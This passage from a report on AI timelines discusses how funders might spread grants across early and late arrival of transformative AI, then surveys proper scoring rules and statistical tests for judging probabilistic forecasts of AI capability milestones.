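Its spending is hard to compare with Cook and Corlouer's recommendations because the percentage spent each year depends on how much of its donors' wealth is counted as reserved for AI. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the wealth of its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, at about $11 billion, plus roughly $10 billion in their foundation. A billion dollars a year for AI is about 5% of that total, but it would be about 32% of the amount reserved for AI if the couple had set aside 15% of their wealth, as Cook and Corlouer assumed.

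The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has said less about timing, and neither of two news accounts of its $1 billion grant pledge mentions a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation promised the money over the following year, after an earlier commitment of $25 billion with no time frame. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years, though the foundation had given away only about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes plans for health research and for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and protection against biological threats.

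In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a member of the foundation's board, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two. He was speaking only for himself, so his view can't be treated as the foundation's policy.

### The case for a portfolio

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around either a short or a long timeline. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% band from 3 to 100 years away. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives AI a 28% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. Planning only for the most likely term, the next one, would ignore 65% of the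 probability.

Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability, because the world will be least prepared then. But he also thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives a 20% chance that transformative AI comes sooner than that, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, it would keep less than half. Even then, it could be worth writing if it were several times better than the author's next best option.

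Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours acting soon. His conclusion is about the whole community's portfolio, so one person or foundation can specialise in early arrival if others cover later dates. That requires knowing what the others are doing, which Ord admits is hard. He suspects that the field already hedges strongly towards early arrival, but a commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagreed and thought that relatively too much effort was going into solving alignment.

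### How much extra weight early arrival deserves

People who would go further than Ord argue that few others are preparing for a very early arrival, and that AI is more likely to take over if it arrives soon. If so, a dollar spent preparing for early arrival might reduce the risk more than a dollar spent preparing for later arrival.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but also gives reasons to focus on longer timelines. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, funders could increase their resources and understand the problem better. The paper also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because rapid change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Reducing takeover risk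 by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that standard, but funders probably have more influence with the 2035 date. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027 because new projects take time to build and researchers take time to train. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses another reason to keep some money, which is that funders might later be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

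The 30–50% figure is a rough judgement, and the note expresses less confidence than usual in its methods. The note's point about spending has some support from Coefficient Giving, which says staff time is the main limit on its impact. But Coefficient Giving also expects to nearly triple its AI commitments in one year, so funders may be able to speed up spending more than the note suggests.

In the worked example, the split is still the best choice if each point of benefit before 2029 counts double. The foundation should put everything into security only if those points count more than about 3.3 times as much as later ones. A funder can therefore give early arrival substantial extra weight without abandoning slower projects.

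### Whether more timeline research would help

Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts don't affect what people should do. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, and believes the risk has clearly been too high and too close for at least two years. She advises anyone whose strategy changes with every new model to find a more robust strategy. But she accepts that a good forecast can guide someone's own work and help persuade others.

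Some readers replied that narrower distributions would help people make decisions. Campaigners need to know whether the current US government will still be in power at the critical time, and students need to know whether they have time for a long degree. Safety researchers want to know whether the most powerful systems will resemble today's, and philanthropists need to decide when to spend.

The worked example supports both sides. Knowing the arrival period for certain would raise the expected benefit by about a quarter, from 12.8 to 15.9. But a study that moved the estimated chance of early arrival from 30% to 20% or 40% wouldn't change the grants.

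Decisions about how fast to spend are more sensitive to timelines than choices between projects, because the best spending rate doesn't stay the same across a wide range of forecasts. In Cook and Corlouer's hard case, moving the median from 2030 to 2040 cuts the recommended rate from 35% to 8% a year. Timeline research may therefore be worth more to a foundation deciding how much money to keep than to one choosing between projects. But the gap between the two spending models suggests that a foundation deciding how much to keep would also need better evidence about what its money can achieve.

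## Scoring rules for dates, levels and whole paths

A foundation deciding how fast to spend may have to choose between forecasters whose median dates are decades apart. Once some outcomes are known, scores can help it choose, but only if the scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that AI crosses a threshold this year. One simple penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AI crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Another is the square of that gap, known as the Brier score.

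| Stated probability | Expected penalty, plain gap | Expected penalty, squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 15% | 0.255 | 0.1275 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 15% chance does best on average by saying 0% when the score is the plain gap between forecast and outcome, and by saying 15% when the score is the squared gap.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report makes their expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives several plausible rules that are not strictly proper. One adds the squared error to the variance of the forecast, so forecasters do best by reporting a single number with no uncertainty. Another awards a point when the outcome the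 forecaster considered most probable happens. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasters who choose the same most probable outcome get the same score, however different the rest of their distributions are.

Organisers of real forecasting contests have used improper scoring rules. Until 2018/2019, the FluSight Challenge, run by the US Centers for Disease Control, gave credit for probability placed close to the outcome as well as exactly on it (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*). A similar rule would work badly for AI milestones. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a milestone will arrive in either 2027 or 2029, with equal chances, and a contest adds up the probability she placed within one year of the true date. She can guarantee a perfect score by giving 100% to 2028, even though she is sure the milestone won't arrive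 that year.

### One level at one date

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome. For a continuous quantity such as a time horizon, it uses the height of the predictive distribution at the outcome:

log score = log f(y)

Here f is the forecaster's probability density and y is the outcome. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for all the other scores below.

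Forecasters who publish only a band don't provide a density. The interval score needs only the lower end l and the upper end u of a band that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the band)

For an 80% band, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the band costs 10. The earlier worked example implies an 80% band of 1.92 to 4.10 doublings of the time horizon in a year. Compare it with a more confident forecaster's band of 2.5 to 3.1:

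- The wide band scores 2.18, its width, whether the outcome is 3.0 or 4.0 doublings.
- The narrow band scores 0.6 if the outcome is 3.0. If the outcome is 4.0, it misses by 0.9 and scores 0.6 + 10 × 0.9, or 9.6.

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the wide band has the better expected score whenever the chance of 4.0 is above about 18%.

Raising the upper end of the band slightly always adds the extra width to the forecaster's penalty, but it subtracts ten times that width whenever the outcome is above the band. These effects balance when the chance of an outcome above the band is 10%, so the forecaster does best by reporting her true 90% quantile. The same argument applies to the lower end. But the score doesn't depend on where in the band the outcome falls, and two very different distributions can share the same 10% and 90% quantiles.

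The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the outcome did turn out to be at or below x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for "will the outcome be at most x?", added up over every possible x. An equivalent formula is easier to use with simulations:

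CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second offsets part of the penalty that the first places on spread, so forecasters have no incentive to understate their uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so it can score a headline figure and a full distribution on the same scale.

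The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS for forecasters who publish a median m and K bands:

weighted interval score = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of band k)] / (K + ½)

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in the United States, used this score with 11 bands. Bracher and colleagues point out that the score splits into the width of the bands and the penalties for forecasting too low and too high, which shows why a forecaster did badly.

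The next table shows all four scores for the two forecasters. For the scores that need more than a band, it treats each band as the middle 80% of a bell curve. The weighted interval score uses only the median and the 80% band.

| Score | Wide, outcome 3.0 | Wide, outcome 4.0 | Narrow, outcome 3.0 | Narrow, outcome 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| CRPS | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
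| Weighted interval score | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.76 | −1.43 | 0.17 | −12.61 |

Under every score, the narrow forecast does better if the outcome is 3.0 and the wide one does better if it is 4.0, but the size of the penalty for the narrow forecast's miss differs greatly. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecaster's penalty at 4.0 is less than twice the wide forecaster's. Under the log score, the narrow forecaster would need about a dozen successes to make up for the miss.

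The log score is minus infinity if a forecaster gave the outcome zero probability. FluSight's organisers prevented this by cutting scores off at −10, but a log score with a cut-off is no longer proper.

The log score and the weighted interval score can also rank two forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, such as the hospital beds needed on a certain day. One has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has an average of 80 and a narrower spread. If the outcome is 190, the log score slightly favours the first, because its wider spread made 190 a little less improbable. The weighted interval score favours the second, because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have been better off with the second forecast, which would have led it to prepare 128 beds rather than 118. A planner who most fears outcomes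 that a forecaster had practically ruled out may still prefer the log score.

### Hours or doublings

Misses of equal size in doublings can get very different scores in hours. Starting from 12 hours, the narrow band of 2.5 to 3.1 doublings runs from 68 to 103 hours. An outcome 0.9 doublings above the band is 192 hours, and one 0.9 doublings below it is 36 hours. Both outcomes have an interval score of 9.6 when measured in doublings, but in hours the high outcome scores 926 and the low one 350.

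The distortion grows over time. If the time horizon doubles every 130 days, a forecast that is off by the same number of doublings a year later has an error seven times as large in hours, so an average error over several years mostly reflects the final year. Epidemic forecasters have the same problem. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) scores estimates of how common each coronavirus variant is, and its scores rise with the number of virus sequences that laboratories happen to analyse.

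Exponential growth adds a roughly constant number of doublings each year, so scores in doublings treat early and late forecasts more equally. They also treat an overestimate by a factor of two the same as an underestimate by a factor of two. The rules stay proper in either unit. The choice of unit doesn't affect how forecasters rank under the log score, because changing it adds the same amount to every forecaster's score.

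Scoring in hours is better when the losses depend on hours. The testing group in the earlier example lost the same amount for each hour its longest task was too short, so a score in hours would match its losses.

### Dates that have not arrived

Forecasts of crossing dates are harder to score because many of the crossings haven't happened yet. Statisticians call such dates censored. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

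Scoring only the milestones that have already happened favours forecasters who expected everything early. Suppose forecasters give dates for ten milestones, and three arrive within two years. Scoring only those three gives no credit to forecasters who correctly thought the other seven would take longer. A forecaster who knew the rule in advance would get the best expected score by putting all her probability before the scoring date.

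Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, treat the forecast in the same way as the outcome. If the scorer can see only what happens up to date c, all the probability that the forecast places after c goes into one category, "not yet". The scorer then applies an ordinary proper score. For the log score this gives:

- log f(y), if the event happened on date y
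- log(1 − F(c)), if it hasn't happened by date c

In the worked example, the chance that the frontier reaches 167 hours by 5 August 2027 is 63%. If it hasn't by then, the forecaster's log score is log(0.37), or −0.99. Someone who had given 90% would score log(0.10), or −2.30.

For the CRPS, the scorer stops the integral at date c. If the scorer checks only at fixed dates, this amounts to adding up the Brier scores for whether the crossing has happened by each date. In the worked example, the forecast probabilities are roughly 0%, 15%, 63% and 91% at four half-yearly checks, the last on 5 February 2028. The table compares that forecast with a headline forecast that the crossing will certainly fall between February and August 2027.

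| Crossing | Full distribution | Headline forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 to February 2027 | 0.87 | 1 |
| February to August 2027 | 0.17 | 0 |
| August 2027 to February 2028 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Not by February 2028 | 1.25 | 2 |

If the worked example's probabilities are right, the expected score is 0.44 for the full distribution and 0.61 for the headline forecast. The method also works for forecasters who think the event may never happen, because "never" falls into the "not yet" category.

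No score can assess what a forecaster said about dates after the scoring date. Two forecasters who give the same probabilities for every date up to 2028 will get identical scores in 2028, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other a median of 2100.

#### Which scores stay proper

The rules above are enough when everyone knows the scoring date in advance. In medical studies, patients drop out at different times, and the scorer has to allow for how likely each patient was to stay in the study. Some popular ways of doing this are improper.

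| Score for dates | Is it proper? |
|---|---|
| Censored log score | Yes, if the end of observation is unrelated to the event date |
| CRPS and quantile scores cut off at the end of observation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Brier score weighted by the chance of still being under observation | Yes, if the weights are correct |
| The same kinds of score with weights taken from the forecast being judged | Not necessarily |
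| Survival-CRPS, proposed in 2020 | Not necessarily |

The Survival-CRPS fails because its integral extends past the end of observation only if the event has happened by then. Forecasters can therefore lose points for putting probability on late dates, but never gain any.

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proved that versions of four standard scores are proper under certain conditions. Some of these versions need weights that depend on the true distribution of event dates, which nobody knows in practice. Jonkers and colleagues tested taking the weights from each forecast instead, scoring the true distribution and four wrong ones under four patterns of censoring. Some of the scores that used forecast-based weights ranked the true distribution second, and in one pattern three of them ranked it last. The scores that did not take weights from the forecast always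 ranked it first.

The condition about the end of observation can easily fail for AI. METR's task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so observation ends when AI gets too good for the test. The lack of an observed crossing of 167 hours is then not evidence that progress was slow, and a scorer who treats it as "not yet" will favour forecasters who expected late dates. Scorers can avoid this by choosing a threshold that the test can measure or agreeing in advance on a replacement test.

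### What per-date scores miss

Forecasters often publish forecast levels for several dates, and a scorer can average the CRPS over all of them. The average is a proper score, but it doesn't account for how the levels on different dates are related.

Suppose two forecasters predict the frontier's level at two dates, measured in standard deviations from the forecast median, so that 1 means faster progress than expected and −1 means slower. Both give a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, at each date. The first forecaster thinks the two levels are unrelated, with a correlation of 0. The second thinks they have a correlation of 0.9, so a field ahead of forecast at the first date will probably still be ahead at the second.

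The forecasters disagree about something important to a company that designs a safeguard now and decides later whether to build it. But they make the same forecast for each single date, so their CRPS is 0.60 at each date whether the outcome is (1, 1) or (1, −1).

The joint log score compares them properly by taking the logarithm of the density that each forecaster gave to the whole path:

joint log score = log f(y₁, y₂, …)

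If the outcome is (1, 1), where an early lead lasts, the first forecaster scores −2.84 and the second scores −1.53. If it is (1, −1), where the lead disappears, the first still scores −2.84 but the second scores −11.01.

The joint log score also equals the log score for the first date plus the log score for the second date given the first. The second forecaster's score of −11.01 came mainly from the second date. Given a value of 1 at the first date, this forecaster expected about 0.9 at the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the outcome of −1 was more than four standard deviations below the expected value.

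### Three scores for a whole path

The joint log score is strictly proper and responds to errors in the levels, the spread and the relationships between dates. But it requires a density for the whole path, and simulations such as the AI Futures Project's produce only a collection of paths. A scorer can estimate a density from these paths, but *Scoring rule nets* (2024) dropped the log score from its comparison partly because the result depended a good deal on the estimation method. One bad miss can also dominate the joint log score.

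The energy score needs only sample paths. Gneiting and Raftery introduced it as an extension of the CRPS:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

X and X′ are now whole paths drawn from the forecast, y is the actual path, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, with each date as one dimension. The energy score is strictly proper, so in principle any error in the forecast worsens the expected score.

The variogram score concentrates on the differences between dates. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed it:

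variogram score = Σ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)², added up over all pairs of dates i and j

The power p is usually 0.5 or 1, and the scorer can give some pairs more weight than others. The score is proper but not strictly proper. If every forecast level is too high by the same amount, the differences between dates are still right and the variogram score does not change. In an AI forecast measured in doublings, an error in the starting horizon would shift every level this way, so the variogram score is not enough on its own. It also ignores the direction of change, because it uses only the size of each difference.

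Here are the scores for the two forecasters, with p = 0.5:

| Score | (1, 1), correlation 0 | (1, 1), correlation 0.9 | (1, −1), correlation 0 | (1, −1), correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Joint log score (higher is better) | −2.84 | −1.53 | −2.84 | −11.01 |
| Energy score | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Variogram score | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

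All three path scores pick the right forecaster each time, but the energy scores are much closer together than the others.

#### The dispute over the energy score

Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, argued that this weak response is a serious limitation. They calculated the most that ignoring correlation can worsen the expected score when the forecast for each date is right and everything follows a normal distribution. If the values on two dates always move together, a forecaster who treats them as unrelated has an expected energy score only 7.4% worse than a perfect forecaster's. With hundreds of dates, the difference is still below 15%. Less extreme errors have an even smaller effect, such as under 2% when the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecaster says 0.4. Errors in the average level have a much larger effect.

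They also warned about estimating the score from simulations. In a wind power forecast with 645 dimensions, computing time limited them to ten sample paths for each of a year's hourly forecasts, and scoring even those took over 12 hours on eight processor cores. With so few paths, random error can easily hide a difference of a few per cent.

In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), Ziel and Berk found that when the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast was 0.3, the energy score changed by only 5%, compared with about 25% for the variogram score. They also tested a version of the energy score that separates the relationships between dates from the forecasts for each date. Its percentage changes were much larger, but they found that it was not necessarily better than the ordinary energy score.

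Percentage differences are a poor way to compare scores, because adding 100 to everyone's score would make every percentage tiny without changing the ranking. A score distinguishes two forecasters better when the average gap between them is large compared with how much that gap varies from one outcome to the next. If the true correlation in the example above is 0.9, the forecaster who says 0 has an expected energy score about 4% worse than the other forecaster's, while her expected variogram score is more than four times as high. But under both of these scores and the joint log score, the gap varies between outcomes by roughly its own average size. A scorer would therefore need a similar number of observed paths to identify the better forecaster with any of the three, provided there are enough simulated paths to calculate the scores accurately.

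The scores can differ more in realistic cases than in this simple example. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) compared four scores on financial data and found that the energy score was generally worse at telling models apart. The variogram score with p = 0.5 picked the wrong model least often. The study recommends using several scores. For AI forecasts, where the starting level and the growth rate are both uncertain, the energy score is a reasonable test of whose paths were closest overall. The variogram score can show whether a forecaster understood how the values at different dates relate to each other.

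### Newer path scores

Research on path scores has grown since 2025 because new forecasting models can generate whole paths. Much of it uses a principle that Pic and colleagues set out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024). A proper score applied to any feature of the path is still proper, and so is a sum of such scores. Google, for example, needs to know how far capabilities could rise between two assessments of its models. A scorer could find the largest such rise in each simulated path and use the CRPS to compare the distribution of these rises with the largest actual rise.

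*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines six scores of this kind. Two are the energy and variogram scores. Three apply the CRPS to the path's total, its maximum and the first date on which it crosses a threshold. If the path doesn't cross the threshold within the forecast period, *PathFM* sets the crossing date to one step after the forecast ends, the same cut-off method that keeps the CRPS proper for censored dates.

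The sixth is an energy score for the first level and each later change, instead of the levels themselves. It is also strictly proper, because the start and the changes together determine the path. It would suit AI forecasts well. If a forecaster starts one doubling too high but gets all the growth right, all four levels in a four-date path are one doubling too high, and the path's distance from the actual path is 2. If the start and the changes are compared instead, only the start is wrong, and the distance is 1.

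Yao and colleagues tested the scores on 94 forecasting tasks. TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that gives quantiles for each date separately, beat their own PathFM model on a standard benchmark of per-date accuracy. PathFM came first on the combined path score (higher is better), with 0.55 for its larger version and 0.49 for TimesFM-3. To score TimesFM-3 on paths, they had to turn its quantiles into paths by assuming how the dates were related. The forecasts for each date stayed the same, but the score was 0.49 when the dates were treated as unrelated, 0.46 when they all moved together, and 0.52 when the relationship was estimated from past errors.

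The researchers designed both the benchmark and the model that won it, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Their combined score divides each forecaster's result by that of a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such relative scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. A scorer who wants forecasters to report what they believe should therefore use the six scores without this division.

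The *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025) is a more general method that compares paths using their signatures, sets of numbers that record how a path's changes combine and in what order. The score is strictly proper under some mathematical conditions, and its developers applied it to weather forecasts. A forecaster would have trouble learning from a bad score, though, because a signature has no everyday meaning. An AI forecast with four or five dates also has little detail for a signature to capture, so the simpler scores are probably enough.

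Scorers can check whether a path score depends on the relationships between dates. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) does this for weather forecasts at several stations by shuffling the simulated values at each station separately. This keeps each station's set of values but removes the links between stations. For an AI forecast, the scorer would shuffle the levels at each date among the simulated paths. If the score hardly changes, the scorer can learn little from it about whether the forecaster got the relationships right.

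*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) recommends path scores for threshold crossings. This is right for quantities that can fall, but an AI capability frontier never falls, so per-date scores are sufficient for its crossing date. The paper also suggests that a good CRPS combined with a bad energy score reveals wrong relationships between dates. This check is of limited use because, as Pinson and Tastu showed, wrong relationships alone may barely change the energy score.

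### Matching the score to the decision

Some scores are simply a decision maker's losses in another form. The newsvendor rule tells a company which quantile of the crossing date to be ready by. The quantile score, also called the pinball loss, judges a forecast q of that quantile, where τ is the quantile's probability:

- τ × (y − q), if the crossing date y comes after q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y), if it comes before q

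The safeguard described earlier costs the company $1 million for each month it is early and a net $9 million for each month it is late, so τ is 0.1. If the crossing comes five months after q, the score is 0.5 and the company has spent $5 million on unnecessary upkeep. If the crossing comes two months before q, the score is 1.8 and the company loses $18 million. The score is always the company's loss divided by $10 million, so the forecaster with the lowest average score would have saved the company the most money.

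For a yes-or-no question, the best score depends on the ratio of the safeguard's cost to the loss it would prevent. Gneiting and Raftery explain that every well-behaved proper score is a weighted mixture of the losses at different cost-loss ratios. The Brier score weights every ratio equally. The log score weights a ratio q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a ratio of 0.001 counts about 250 times as much as a ratio of 0.5. The log score is therefore more suitable when a cheap safeguard could prevent an enormous loss, while the Brier score is more suitable when many users with different ratios share one forecast.

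| Decision | Forecast needed | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to start a safeguard now | Chance of a crossing within the lead time | Brier score |
| Whether to pay a little to prevent an enormous loss | The same, for a very unlikely crossing | Log score |
| When a safeguard should be ready | One quantile of the crossing date | Quantile score, cut off at the scoring date |
| How long the longest test task should be | One quantile of the level | Quantile score, in hours |
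| How to divide grants between early and late arrival | Distribution over crossing dates | Censored log score, or CRPS cut off at the scoring date |
| Whose published bands to rely on | Median and bands at several dates | Weighted interval score, in doublings |
| How often to test models | Largest rise between two tests | CRPS of that rise |
| Whether to design now and build later | Whole paths | Joint log score if there is a density, otherwise energy and variogram scores together |

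## Testing a forecaster when there is only one history

A forecaster can score well by luck. In the earlier comparison, the narrow band outscored the wide one if AI's time horizon doubled three times in a year, even if the wide band better described what anyone could know. Statistical tests estimate how likely luck is to produce a given record. The tester assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are right and calculates the chance of results at least as bad as the actual ones. Testers commonly reject the assumption if this chance, called the p-value, is below 5%.

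### Counting hits and misses

The simplest test counts how many outcomes fall outside the forecaster's bands. The table shows how many misses it takes to reject a claim of 80% coverage at the 5% level, and how often the test rejects that claim when the bands' true coverage is 60%.

| Independent outcomes | Misses needed to reject 80% coverage | Chance of catching 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 18% |
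| 10 | 5 | 37% |
| 20 | 8 | 58% |
| 29 | 10 | 79% |

A forecaster with 60% coverage misses twice as often as she claims, yet after ten outcomes the test will probably not have caught her. The usual formula for the number of outcomes needed is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

A one-sided test that limits false alarms to 5% needs about 109 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that bands meant to cover 80% of outcomes cover only 70%. Bands can also be too wide, but a perfect record is weak evidence of this until it is long. A forecaster with true 80% coverage has a 41% chance of four hits in a row, and the chance of a perfect record drops below 5% only at 14 outcomes.

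Counting hits ignores where in the band the outcomes fell. Ten outcomes inside the band but above the median would give excellent coverage, but a calibrated forecaster has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten independent outcomes all falling above the median. The probability integral transform records where each outcome fell, as the probability the forecaster gave to values at or below it. In the worked example, a time horizon of 150 hours on 5 February 2027 would have a transform of 0.81.

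A calibrated forecaster's transforms should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clustering at both ends means her bands are too narrow, clustering in the middle means they are too wide, and clustering near 1 means she keeps forecasting too low. If she publishes simulations, a tester can instead use the outcome's rank among them. With 19 simulated levels, the actual level has 20 possible positions, and each should be equally common.

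Passing these tests doesn't prove skill. A forecaster who gives the same broad distribution for growth every year may be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about which years will be fast, so testers also need to score the forecasts.

### Testing a whole path

The tests above assume independent outcomes, but the points on one forecast path are usually far from independent. As calculated earlier, four yearly 80% bands contain the whole path with a probability of 41% if the errors are independent and 80% if they move together fully. In the worked example they move together fully because the doubling time never changes, so if it is below 89 days, the frontier is above the band every year.

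How strongly four misses in four years count against a forecaster depends on how correlated the errors are. A calibrated forecaster would miss all four years with a probability of 0.2% if the errors are independent, but 20% if they move together.

A tester who knows how the errors should be related can allow for this. Jordà and Marcellino (2007), in *Path Forecast Evaluation*, show how to split a path into separate surprises:

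W = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_H²

Here z₁ is the error at the first date, in standard deviations. Each later z is the difference between that date's error and the error the forecaster should have expected after seeing the earlier ones, also in standard deviations. If the forecast is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, W has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per date, which gives a p-value for the path.

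In the earlier outcome, the frontier was one standard deviation above the forecast at the first date and one below it at the second. Both levels lie inside the 80% bands. For the forecaster who considered the dates unrelated, W is 2 and the p-value is 37%. For the one who expected a correlation of 0.9, W is 20 and the p-value is about 1 in 22,000. One path was enough to reject her forecast because she had made a strong claim that an early lead would last.

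The set of paths that pass this test is an ellipse for two dates and can't be drawn on an ordinary chart for four, so Jordà and Marcellino offer a rectangular substitute based on a method by the statistician Scheffé. In their example, 75% of each shock to a quantity carries over into the next period. Ordinary 95% bands are ±1.96 at the first date and ±2.45 at the second, while their simultaneous bands are ±1.73 and ±3.03. In the version published in 2010, they report simulations in which their regions had roughly the right coverage and ordinary bands were "vastly off the mark".

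The rectangular bands in the two-date example contain the whole path only about 91% of the time, the same as the ordinary bands. They can't reach 95% because the error at the first date alone exceeds 1.73 in over 8% of cases. The cautious method, which uses a wider pointwise band at each date, gives ±2.24 and ±2.80 and contains the whole path slightly more than 95% of the time. Anyone who plans to test an AI forecast with a simultaneous band should first check the band's coverage on simulated paths.

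Many AI forecasters publish quantiles for each date without saying how the dates are related. *Empirical Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Path-Forecasts* (Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino, 2010) addresses a similar problem, where the forecaster's model is unknown or only approximate. Past forecast errors can help to estimate how the dates are related, but few AI forecasters have a long enough record of errors.

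If the forecaster publishes simulated paths, the tester can summarise each path by one number, such as the largest rise between two dates, and rank the actual path among them. One history gives only one rank for each feature. If the actual path has the largest rise among 20 paths, counting itself, the p-value is 5%. A tester who tries ten unrelated features has a 40% chance of finding at least one result that extreme by luck, and therefore has to choose the feature before seeing the outcome.

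### How slowly independent outcomes arrive

Testing a new forecast provides more evidence than checking more points on an old one. If a forecaster issues a one-year forecast every January, she can correct last year's error before making the next one, so a good forecaster's errors should be roughly independent. But collecting 29 outcomes this way would take 29 years, and METR's record begins with models from 2019.

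Issuing one-year forecasts every quarter doesn't solve the problem. The January and April forecasts share nine months of history, so a burst of progress in the summer affects both. Three-month forecasts issued each quarter don't overlap, and testing 29 of them takes about seven years. However, a forecaster who is slow to update may repeat the same mistake for several quarters. If hits and misses have a correlation of 0.5 from one quarter to the next, halving with each further quarter, the tester needs about 87 quarters, or nearly 22 years, to get the same evidence. Success at three months is also weak evidence of accuracy three years ahead.

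Longer forecasts do allow one consistency check, which *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) uses. A good forecaster's expected quantile loss can't fall as she looks further ahead, because she has less information. If her two-year forecasts are systematically better than her one-year forecasts, she is wasting information at the shorter range.

### Comparing two forecasters

A funder may only need to know which of two forecasters is better. Diebold and Mariano's test, published in 1995, takes the difference between their penalties on each outcome and asks whether the average difference could be chance:

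test statistic = average difference / standard error of the average

Suppose A's penalty exceeds B's by 0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3 in four years. B did better in three of them, and the average difference is 0.15, but the standard error is about 0.10. Two equally good forecasters would produce a gap this large more than one time in five. If the same pattern held over 12 years in total, the p-value would be about 1%.

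*Forecasting* (2020) notes that one of the test's conditions is that the difference in penalties is covariance stationary, which means that its average, variance and correlations over time don't change. AI may break this condition. A forecaster who expects steady growth could do better than a rival until AI starts to speed up AI research, and worse afterwards. The average difference over both periods would then be a poor guide to the next year.

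*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) relaxes the condition with a test that searches all start dates, end dates and forecast lengths for a period in which one method did better. Because the test adjusts for the number of periods searched, it needs a long record.

Another difficulty arises when one model includes the other as a special case. For example, the AI Futures Project's simulation can produce simple exponential growth with the right settings. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) states that the Diebold–Mariano test is generally invalid for such pairs, but valid if both forecasters always re-estimate their models on a moving window of past data.

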